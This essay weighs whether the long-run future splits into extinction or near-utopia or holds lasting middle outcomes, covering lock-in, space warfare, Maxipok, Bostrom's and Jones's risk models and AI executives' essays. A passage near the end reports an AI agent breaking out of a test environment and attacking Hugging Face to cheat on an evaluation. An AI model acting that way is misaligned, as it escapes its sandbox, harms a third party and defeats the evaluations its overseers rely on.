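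Forethought expects that most future beings will be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, so a regime could maintain such an order without fear by creating citizens who sincerely support it. Well-meaning people could do something similar by accident. If moral views improve mainly because new generations grow up and think differently, a society that designs its successors to share its views might stop improving. This seems more likely than a tyrant's plan to make a middle outcome last, since almost every generation thinks its morals are about right.

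### Whether the first division of space would hold

A world with several rival powers could also settle into a permanent arrangement if none of them could conquer the others. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, imagines a war between two civilisations that each use every star in their own galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. If the defender has the advantage, attackers would lose more than they gained, and there would probably be little violence.

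*Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to think that a group could defend a star system even against a much richer attacker. The distances are enormous, and it is hard to hit a particular target from light-years away. The defender can also shield itself with clouds of dust and threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hopes to take.

Invaders also have to stop when they arrive. As Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, they can't count on finding friendly equipment to slow them down, so they have to bring fuel for braking and spend more energy at launch to accelerate that fuel. If a ship travels at speed *v* and its engine's exhaust leaves at speed *u*, both as fractions of the speed of light, then the mass it needs before braking, per tonne that comes to rest, is

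((1 + *v*) / (1 − *v*))^(1 / 2*u*)

If a ship's exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship travelling at half the speed of light must start braking with a total mass, including fuel, of 243 tonnes for every tonne that stops. At 80% of the speed of light, it must start with about 59,000 tonnes.

A projectile meant only to destroy its target needs no braking fuel, so ruining a star system may be much easier than capturing one. The target might also get little warning, since a projectile launched from four light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about 15 days after the light from its launch. Borders could then depend on the threat of retaliation, which is less reassuring than a strong defense. All of this is guesswork about weapons nobody has built, and the essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* opens with a warning that its author isn't a physicist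 and could easily be wrong about details.

If defenders do have the advantage, the initial division of the stars matters a great deal. Settlers might keep whatever they reach first, which would favor the most powerful, while an auction would favor the richest. People could trade stars later, but what they had to trade would depend on that first division. The division could come soon after superintelligence, because the energy needed is small compared with the sun's output. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of that output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach.

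The argument for displacement conflicts with this picture. According to the takeoff essay, defence may have the advantage for a while, but no defence is likely to hold out against whoever first seized the resources of whole galaxies. MacAskill and Assadi think a star system might hold out even then. Neither side has a calculation that would settle the disagreement.

Even if MacAskill and Assadi are right, distance protects only groups that have a star to themselves. People on a protected Earth would share the sun with far more powerful beings, who could reach Earth quickly or block its sunlight. So a universe divided among several strong groups looks much more durable than a small human enclave that survives because an AI tolerates it.

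### From ten years of power to permanent power

A government doesn't need any of this technology when it first takes power. Forethought imagines world leaders who can expect to stay in office for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. In each row below, the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power during the first ten years.

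| What happens after the first ten years | Still in power after 1,000 years | Still in power after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| The risk stays at 10% every ten years | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| Each period is twice as long as the last, with a 10% risk per period | about 50% | 6% |
| Each period is twice as long, and the risk per period halves | 81% | 81% |

In the last row, the risks over all future periods add up to only 20%, however long the leaders rule, and most of that risk comes in the first few decades. Someone who watched the first ten years couldn't tell the three cases apart.

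The leaders would have reasons to stay in power. They might live indefinitely and enjoy their power throughout, and their AI advisers could tell them how to keep it. Idealistic leaders would have a reason too, since giving up power would risk letting fascists take it one day.

Good values could last in the same way. The framers of the United States constitution wrote liberal principles into a document that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States leads the world into the age of superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those principles, the framers will have shaped the very long-term future, though the institutions may change a lot.

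In the Forethought paper, MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, by about a third. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than extinction or AI taking control from people. If he is right, about two-thirds of the variance will remain in 2100, so much will still be unsettled.

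### Why a locked-in order might still change

An AI that enforces a constitution has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns may change what it does. If the constitution protects "persons" and the AI meets a kind of digital mind that its makers never imagined, it has to decide whether such minds are persons. Many decisions like this could gradually change the meaning of the constitution.

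Checking against the original AI helps less than it seems to, because the original doesn't know about these minds and can't judge the case until someone explains them. That new evidence may then shift its own concept of a person in the same direction. James Madison would have a similar problem if he could be asked about the air force.

The regime could forbid any learning that might change its concepts, but it might then fail to understand a new threat. This is a serious objection to the claim that a constitution could keep exactly the same meaning for a billion years. It is a weaker objection to a looser lock-in, in which the meaning drifts within limits and one group stays in charge.

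Another objection is that intelligent systems sometimes have good reasons to act at random. A guard who patrols at unpredictable times, for example, is harder to evade. If random choices had even a one-in-a-million chance per century of undoing the constitution, its chance of lasting a billion years would be less than one in 20,000. But the objection works only if some of the random choices could affect whether the constitution survives, and an AI can randomize its patrol times without randomizing its loyalties.

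The broadest objection, which MacAskill and Assadi call persistence scepticism, is that the effects of nearly everything fade. Perhaps in a million years nobody will be able to detect any difference that even world wars and dictatorships made. Extinction looks like the exception, since a civilisation that has died out can't recover.

This argument supports only the rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives, which is narrower than Maxipok, Bostrom's rule about avoiding existential catastrophe. A dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if it never falls, so if every dictatorship eventually fades away, there is no special long-term reason to prevent one.

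The narrower rule also gives no reason to work on alignment for the sake of the long-term future, except where misaligned AI might end civilisation altogether. An AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own, which would still count as of human origin. Most people who worry about extinction would find this hard to accept. But if they reply that an AI civilisation would be far worse than any human one, they are predicting that an event this century will affect the quality of civilisation for a very long time, which persistence sceptics say we can't do.

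Even the effects of extinction may partly fade. Forethought estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, there would be about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the region has a 25% chance of staying empty. Someone who thinks these other civilisations would be about as good as ours on average should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than if nobody could replace us.

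Persistence scepticism doesn't support the two-outcome view's forecast either. It implies that all futures in which we survive have about the same expected score, because nothing we do now makes a predictable difference to them, but that score could be 30 as easily as 95.

### A moderately unjust world government

Suppose a world government takes power soon after human-level AI arrives, and controls the settlement of space. It keeps the peace, and most of its people are rich and free. But its constitution bars a fifth of the population, the descendants of the side that lost a war, from voting or holding office. A future spent entirely under this government would score 60.

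In its first century, the government has a 3% chance of permanently reforming and going on to a near-best future, and a 1% chance of permanently collapsing into catastrophe.

| | Still unjust | Reformed | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one century | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| After a billion years, if the chances stay the same | practically 0% | 75% | 25% |
| After a billion years, if both chances halve every century | 92% | 6% | 2% |

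If the chances stay the same, the injustice lasts 25 centuries on average. That is terrible for the people who live under it, but it is only 0.00025% of a billion years, so the two-outcome view is nearly right. If the chances halve every century, the view is badly wrong, because a permanent middle outcome is by far the most likely future.

The injustice would last only if the AI systems that enforce the constitution protected the voting ban as well as the peace. Somebody would need a reason to make the ban permanent, such as fear of what the excluded people would do with power. The government would also have to keep control of distant settlers, or at least be able to defend itself against them. And the risk of change would have to fall quickly while the government still depended on ordinary officials and soldiers, who might refuse to cooperate.

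Reform requires a constitution that can be amended and people who have both the power and the desire to amend it. The excluded fifth would have little leverage if AI could do their work. They would have to persuade others, and a government that designs its citizens could make that very difficult. Even a successful reform supports the two-outcome view only if it lasts and leads to a near-best future. Giving everyone the vote wouldn't guarantee that, since the voters might be content with a score of 70.

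Displacement by a grabby lineage can't easily begin while the government is strong, because the argument for it depends on there being no dominant authority. The most likely causes of collapse are therefore a failure in the enforcing AI, a split among the rulers, or a group of settlers who get far enough away to build a rival power. The outcome would then depend on who took over. A grabby lineage that felt nothing could bring the score close to zero, while a rebellion by the excluded fifth might raise it.

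The constitution could also permanently forbid conquest and leave nearly everything else, including the vote, for later generations to decide. This would protect the government from being displaced while leaving it free to improve. Whether it reached a near-best future or stayed at 60 would depend on what its people came to want.

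## How assuming two outcomes changes decisions

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, anyone acting for the good of all should try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A charity that followed it would pay for research that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. It would fund work on fair rules for dividing up space only if those rules changed the odds of catastrophe.

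*Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom's best-known argument for putting safety first, concludes that utilitarians should try to make development safe rather than fast. Every year of delay loses a great many happy lives, but a late start would lose very little of a future that could last a billion years.

That argument supports putting safety above speed, but not above improving the quality of the futures in which humanity survives. Maxipok also requires believing that such improvements can't do as much good as safety. Dichotomy, the thesis that futures cluster near zero and near the top whatever we do, would justify this belief given two assumptions that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls fairly innocuous. These are that people can meaningfully change the odds of catastrophe, and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters.

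The first assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction, which scores 0, and a 50% chance of a future that scores 98. A reform that raised every surviving future from 98 to 100 would add one point to the average. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would add 0.98. So even with nothing at all in the middle, the reform would do more good than any safety project that moved the odds by less than a point, and few single projects could move them that far. (A defender of Maxipok can fairly reply that few reforms could improve every surviving future by two points.)

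### When safety makes the future worse

MacAskill and Assadi's main case against Maxipok is a scenario they call Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. Uniting governments under a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase control over citizens, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

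The formula that splits an action's benefit into existential impact and trajectory impact applies directly here. If extinction has a value of 0 and survival without the world government has a value of 1, the world government raises the probability of survival from 0.99 to 1 and lowers the value of survival from 1 to 0.95.

| Part of the benefit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
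| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Total | | −0.04 |

Someone who follows Maxipok looks only at the top row and so supports the world government. The loss is five times as large as the gain, but they ignore it because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

Whether the world government is worth having depends on how long the danger would last. If bioterrorism carried a 1% risk in each of the next six centuries, humanity would have only a 94.1% chance of surviving all six without the world government. Having the world government, with certain survival but only 95% of the value, would then be slightly better. So the case shows that people have to compare how much freedom they would lose with how much safety they would gain, a comparison that Maxipok rules out. It doesn't show that they should usually refuse to give up some freedom for safety.

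Bostrom wrote that Maxipok was at best a rule of thumb, so one counterexample doesn't refute it. The reader who proposed the weaker version of Dichotomy thought Maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good advice, compared with other rules people might realistically follow, and that it was a mistake to call it true or false at all. The reader also complained that MacAskill and Assadi suggest alternatives without showing that people who pursue them would do better on average than people who follow Maxipok. That complaint seems fair, because in practice nobody will know that a new government would make the future exactly 5% worse, and people who try to estimate such effects may often get even the direction wrong.

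Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Another reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but would have much more trouble agreeing on which values to make permanent.

However, some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals don't require agreement about where civilisation should end up. Governments could make treaties on digital minds and space expire unless renewed. They could also temporarily ban claims to resources beyond Earth. These measures put off permanent decisions, and rivals might accept the delay because they disagree.

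MacAskill and Assadi suggest replacing Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The world government qualifies, since even its smaller effect is ten times that size. But a list of every decision above the threshold would be long and uncertain, and a charity using it would still have to choose among them.

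### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Maxipok supports caution, but a model with only two outcomes can also support taking enormous risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejected the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people wouldn't be safe if they chose not to build it. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

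In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. A successful launch leads to treatments that keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

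This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The limit is much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, and higher if it also makes life better. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these figures:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Limit if life is as good as now | Limit if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% |

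Replying to a critic, Bostrom wrote that the model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching increases life expectancy at any risk below 97%. He said it isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

One of those assumptions is that a year of life a thousand years from now matters as much as next year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%.

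The model's most important restriction is that it counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom deliberately left the impersonal perspective, which includes everyone who might ever live, for later work that he said might never get done.

His later models let people choose when to launch. Safety research reduces the risk over time, but people keep dying while they wait. The expected number of years for someone alive today is

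years lived before the launch + (chance of living until the launch) × (chance that it succeeds) × 1,400

Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Launch date | Chance of living until then | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| In 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 |
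| In 40 years | 37% | 0.7% | 537 |

Someone who counts only people alive today would choose to have superintelligence in 9.4 years, when there is still a 19% chance of extinction. Someone who also counts the next billion years of generations would much rather wait 40 years, when the risk would be below 1%, provided other dangers were small. These two people agree on every probability and both expect either a wonderful future or extinction, but they choose different dates because they disagree about whose lives count.

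Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found a similar contrast. Because other dangers accumulate while humanity waits, accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be rational even for humanity as a whole. People who care only about their own survival should be willing to accept larger risks.

Bostrom's more realistic models allow for uneven progress in safety. He expects it to be fastest in the first months after developers have a system with broadly human-level abilities, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test how dangerous the system is, they should base the launch date on the results, launching early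 if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries, or governments might exempt military projects. The authorities who enforce the pause might push the world towards totalitarianism, or a brief pause might become a permanent ban. Either of these last two could be a lasting outcome between utopia and extinction. A planner who considers only those two extremes would overlook a safe but authoritarian world.

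### Adding a third outcome

Several readers objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome. For example, a few powerful people might align a superintelligence to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. One reply was that rulers would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did every job better. But some rulers have enjoyed dominating people for its own sake, so the reply is only partly reassuring.

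This example uses invented numbers, not Bostrom's, to show how much a third outcome can matter. A year of life as good as today's counts as 1, and a year no better than being dead counts as 0. Without a launch, the average person gets 40 years at a quality of 1.

| Chance of success | Chance of death | Third outcome | Expected value of launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | None | 140 |
| 10% | 50% | 40% chance of 1,400 years at −0.3 | −28 |
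| 10% | 50% | 40% chance of 1,400 years at 0.5 | 420 |
| 5% | 90% | 5% chance of 1,400 years at 0.8 | 126 |

With only two outcomes, launching seems better, at 140 against 40. In the second row, 40 percentage points of the risk of death become a risk of a very long life that is somewhat worse than death. The total is 140 − 168 = −28, so launching is now worse than not launching, and even worse than immediate death for everyone. (This assumes that people couldn't escape by ending their lives.)

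The last two rows include mediocre futures, but launching is still worthwhile in both. In the third row, launching becomes more attractive because a mediocre life replaces death. In the fourth, half of the successes are slightly disappointing, and the total falls only from 140 to 126. With a 40% chance of the third outcome, as in the middle rows, launching stops being worthwhile only if life in that outcome is valued below about −0.18. Unless the decision is close, a forecaster who ignores mediocre futures will usually still decide correctly whether to launch, but ignoring futures worse than death is a much bigger mistake.

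Mediocre futures can matter much more to the decision of when to launch. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and safety research can't reduce this. If the launch happens now, the group in charge will permanently establish a society where life is 0.6 times as good as it is today. If everyone waits five years, negotiators can agree on a better constitution, and life after the launch will be as good as it is today.

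| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Launch now | Launch in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good on either date | 1,260 | 1,117 |
| Worse if the launch happens now | 756 | 1,117 |

Someone who treats every successful launch as equally good will launch now, because people would die during a delay and the delay wouldn't make the launch any safer. They would wait if they took into account that a successful launch could still lead to a mediocre society.

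### Whether launching or never launching is the real choice

Some readers thought the simple model presented a false choice. It compares a superintelligence that cures ageing with a world where people have no other hope of living much longer. But less general AI systems might help scientists extend life, and people might become wiser and better at cooperating without handing control to a machine.

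The size of this effect depends on how much people could achieve without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine could raise the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 200, the highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy would fall from 97% to 86%. If medicine could raise it to 1,000 years, that risk would fall to 29%.

Bostrom did consider the possibility of a breakthrough in longevity medicine before superintelligence is launched. In one of his scenarios, where the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. It rises to 6.3 years if the death rate drops to its post-superintelligence level before the launch, and to 14.9 years if people also discount the future less. One critic complained that he examined the effects of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it was. Bostrom agreed that better medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said progress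 had so far been slow.

Another critic pointed out that a model based on average life expectancy gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a certainty that 97% of people die. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet that plan would leave about 240 million survivors, who could have descendants and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think the 97% chance that everyone dies is worse.

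Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He added that the plan would treat people very unequally, since a few would gain enormously and the rest would die. Both are good reasons to be more horrified by the plan, but neither affects the point about future generations, who have a chance under the plan and almost certainly none under the gamble.

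In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacked the paper more broadly. He was upset that Bostrom, whose earlier work had done much to draw attention to future generations, had published an analysis that left them out. He also thought the paper ignored what people want. He thought most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would consider the question mad rather than answer 95%, or even 1%.

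Häggström's most important objection is that a few AI companies could launch a superintelligence without anyone else's consent, whereas surgeons ask their patients before operating. He thought that requiring every person on Earth to agree would be too much, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

This is a weakness in the surgery comparison, but a vote would also raise problems. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait. Healthy voters, if they were the majority, could choose a delay that many of these people wouldn't survive.

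Häggström also accused Bostrom of preparing an easy retreat, since Bostrom could answer any criticism of his conclusions by saying he was only working out what follows from one perspective. The paper's title does specify "existing people", and Bostrom wrote that the analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any particular policy. But he presented the surgery comparison as the appropriate one without repeating that it applies only from this perspective, and ended with a slogan that developers could easily take as advice. Häggström's worry that policymakers will miss these limits seems reasonable.

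### Weighing growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit is wealth. In his simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of human extinction, and society decides how many years to continue. Jones said he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

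Society should keep going as long as

(value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) < (growth rate ÷ yearly risk)

An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, so the left-hand side is currently about 6. The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, and the left-hand side rises until it reaches 10.

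How quickly it rises depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
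| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all in any of these cases. A small change in a risk that nobody can measure therefore makes a one-in-three gamble with human survival unacceptable.

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. At γ = 2, on a scale where death is 0 and a year of infinite consumption is 100, a year of average American life today scores 86. On the cosmic yardstick, by contrast, even a common-sense utopia scores almost nothing. Someone who accepts Jones's scale has little reason to risk catastrophe for paradise, because life today already has most of the value that paradise would have.

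In a second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once when society adopts the AI. Jones calculated the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is a future in which consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
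| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does. Halving the death rate justifies far more, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Bostrom's limits are so high for the same reason, since the main benefit he considers is more than a thousand extra years of life.

Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's analysis. If AI brings only wealth, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. If it also halves the death rate, giving them more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because those generations would live longer too. But this assumes society can't get the same medicine later at lower risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay while safety research reduces the danger.

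His model has no middle outcome in which AI makes the economy much richer but most people get little of the gain. Suppose consumption grows by 10% a year on average, but by only 5% for most people, while everyone faces the same 1% risk of extinction. For the majority, the right-hand side of the inequality is 5, so they shouldn't accept even one year of the gamble. A mildly disappointing success barely weakened the case for launching in Bostrom's model, but here it reverses the decision.

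## How company visions keep the good outcome and leave out the bad

The people who decide when to launch a superintelligence will probably include the heads of a few AI companies. Several of them have written essays about the future they hope to build, and critics often complain that these essays keep the utopia from the older debate and leave out the catastrophe. In terms of MacAskill and Assadi's formula, the complaint is that the essays describe *K*, how good the future will be if all goes well, and neglect *P*, the chance that it does. This is a fair criticism of some of the essays but wrong about others.

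Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote the two-part post *Machine intelligence* in 2015, *The Intelligence Age* in 2024 and *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 and *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, set out his plans in a short 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs many AI companies, wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023.

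| Document | Alignment | Catastrophe | Middle outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine intelligence* (2015) | Unsolved, needs research | Human extinction | Almost none |
| *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) | Unnecessary, as AI has no goals of its own | Discussed and rejected | Job loss and inequality, discussed and rejected |
| *The Intelligence Age* (2024) | Not discussed | Wars over scarce computing power, but no extinction | AI as a tool mostly for the rich |
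| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Openly assumed | Left to other writing | Inequality and dictatorship |
| *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | First step of a plan | None | Job loss and concentrated control |
| *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) | A brief mention of safety | None | Humanity living on a dole |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Hard but achievable | Discussed at length | Job loss and concentrated power |

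Every document except the first includes middle outcomes. The early two-outcome texts had the opposite gap, discussing extinction at length but saying little about who gets the money. Where the company essays leave out extinction, they usually keep some smaller problem that they present as one society can handle, so they aren't simply the older view with one half missing.

In his letter, for example, Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry want to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, after which "humanity will live on a dole of its output". He used this middle outcome to argue for Meta's plan, which is to give everybody a superintelligence of their own. He promised that Meta would be rigorous about safety and careful about which models it released openly. But the plan relies on alignment, and he didn't explain how a personal superintelligence would come to want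 what its owner wants. Even if alignment works, a company that runs billions of people's superintelligences on its own computers would have a great deal of power over those people.

Andreessen did discuss the bad outcomes, with a section each on whether AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality and help bad people do bad things. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no more will of its own than a toaster. On inequality, he argued that a technology's owner makes the most money by selling it to as many customers as possible, so everyone ends up with it.

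The toaster argument is weak because the classic case for danger requires only an AI that pursues its task in a way nobody wanted, not one with a will of its own. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst quoted in the article, pointed out that the models hadn't set their own goals and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Andreessen could fairly cite both points, but neither prevented the attack.

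Andreessen's argument about inequality is better, but incomplete. Cheap AI probably will reach nearly everyone, but people also need an income, and access to AI doesn't provide one to a worker it has replaced. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that Andreessen has speculated that venture capital, his own line of work, might be the only job left when AI does everything else.

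DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have mostly described their visions in interviews. In 2025 Hassabis told *Wired* that an era of "radical abundance" should follow if everything goes well. In another interview that spring, he said AI might help end all disease within about a decade, and warned of people misusing AI and systems escaping control. Musk has promised a "universal high income" in a world where work is optional, and has repeatedly put the chance of AI going terribly wrong at between 10% and 20%. That makes him much like the optimist who gives catastrophe a 5% chance, and closer to the two-outcome view than anyone in the table. Both men mention the bad outcome, but a headline about radical abundance can easily omit "if everything goes well".

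### Altman from 2015 to 2026

Altman's writing about superintelligence is the best test of the complaint, because it spans more than a decade and its emphasis has changed so much.

In the first of his 2015 posts, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought it was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing something else than to hate them, and compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to watch the leading projects and suggested that self-improving software should require human intervention before each round of improvement. He wrote that AI might solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that this was "not the default case". He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" (Amodei).

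In June 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015). He and others founded OpenAI that December.

For several years Altman described both the good outcome and the bad one. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, he was still warning that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023). That May, OpenAI called for an international agency to focus on existential risk from superintelligence. In the same month, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (quoted in Amadori et al.).

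*The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, is very different. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes it: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Fortune (2024) reported that Altman expected "massive prosperity" and, eventually, triumphs such as fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics. He admitted that the story wouldn't be entirely positive. But the dangers that heise online picked out in *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* were that people might fight wars over AI if it stayed scarce, and that it might become a tool for the rich. Both are dangers of having too little AI, and the remedy is more chips and electricity, which OpenAI also wanted for its own business.

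Nine months later, *The Gentle Singularity* returned to alignment. Altman proposed solving the alignment problem first, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated" in the hands of any person, company or country. He defined alignment as a robust guarantee that AI systems will act on what people collectively want over the long term, and gave social media feeds as an example of failure because they exploit short-term impulses. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear.

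Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarised Altman's essay as arguing that AI is all upside, though roughly a seventh of the essay is about safety and who gets access. The summary is partly right, because Altman gave no estimate of the chance that the first step would fail and didn't describe what would happen if it did. He wrote that society would make plenty of mistakes, learn from them and adapt quickly. That is a reasonable hope for job losses, but a society that had lost control of a superintelligence might not get the chance to adapt.

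Outside his essays, Altman was more anxious. Weeks after publishing *The Gentle Singularity*, he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next". Lichtenberg (2025) quoted the remark in the headline of *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. But a year later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, Altman called superintelligence "hugely positive" in an interview published in July 2026, within days of the attack on Hugging Face.

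Altman then resumed his warnings. In August he said his two main fears were that people would lose control of AI and that efforts to prevent this would concentrate power in too few hands, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). In October he argued against building a single superintelligence and discussed how hard it is to contain superhuman models, in an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). On 30 November he published an OpenAI post calling for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as saying he would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

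He explained the idea on a podcast from Andreessen's firm that aired on 6 December. 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, reports that the limit would depend on a measure of how well a model predicts text, on safety tests, and on the gap between human and machine intelligence. It could rise as people became more capable or as machines got better at explaining themselves. Altman said he regretted having to argue for a limit, because he naturally wanted technology to go faster. But he wasn't confident that humanity would avoid serious trouble if AI began fully improving itself now. The host, Ben Horowitz, who co-founded the firm with Andreessen, was also worried about the pace.

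The complaint is right about *The Intelligence Age* and half right about *The Gentle Singularity*, but it doesn't describe Altman's overall public position. By the end of 2026 he had gone back to something like his 2015 proposal for human checks on self-improvement, but he now talks mostly about losing control, which includes both extinction and futures in which everyone lives comfortably but no longer makes any decisions.

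### Why Amodei wrote two essays

Amodei deliberately separated the good outcome from the bad. He opened *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining that he usually talks about risks but was now describing a world in which everything goes right, so readers could hardly mistake the essay for a forecast.

He gave four reasons for usually emphasizing the risks. Market forces will bring most of the benefits whatever he does, while the risks depend much more on what people choose to do. A company leader who talks constantly about benefits sounds like a propagandist. Talk of leading humanity to salvation is grandiose, and visions of uploaded minds and space colonies put off people who dislike science fiction. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need something to hope for as well as fear to motivate them.

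The first of these reasons resembles Maxipok. On this view, the good outcome arrives more or less by itself once people have avoided the disasters. The essay gives reasons to doubt this. Amodei was confident that AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of biology into five or ten, and thought human lifespans might double. But he was much less sure that poor countries would share the gains, and saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy over dictatorship. If he was right, a world could avoid every catastrophe and still end up unequal and unfree. Markets wouldn't fix that, and Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies try to stay ahead in AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits.

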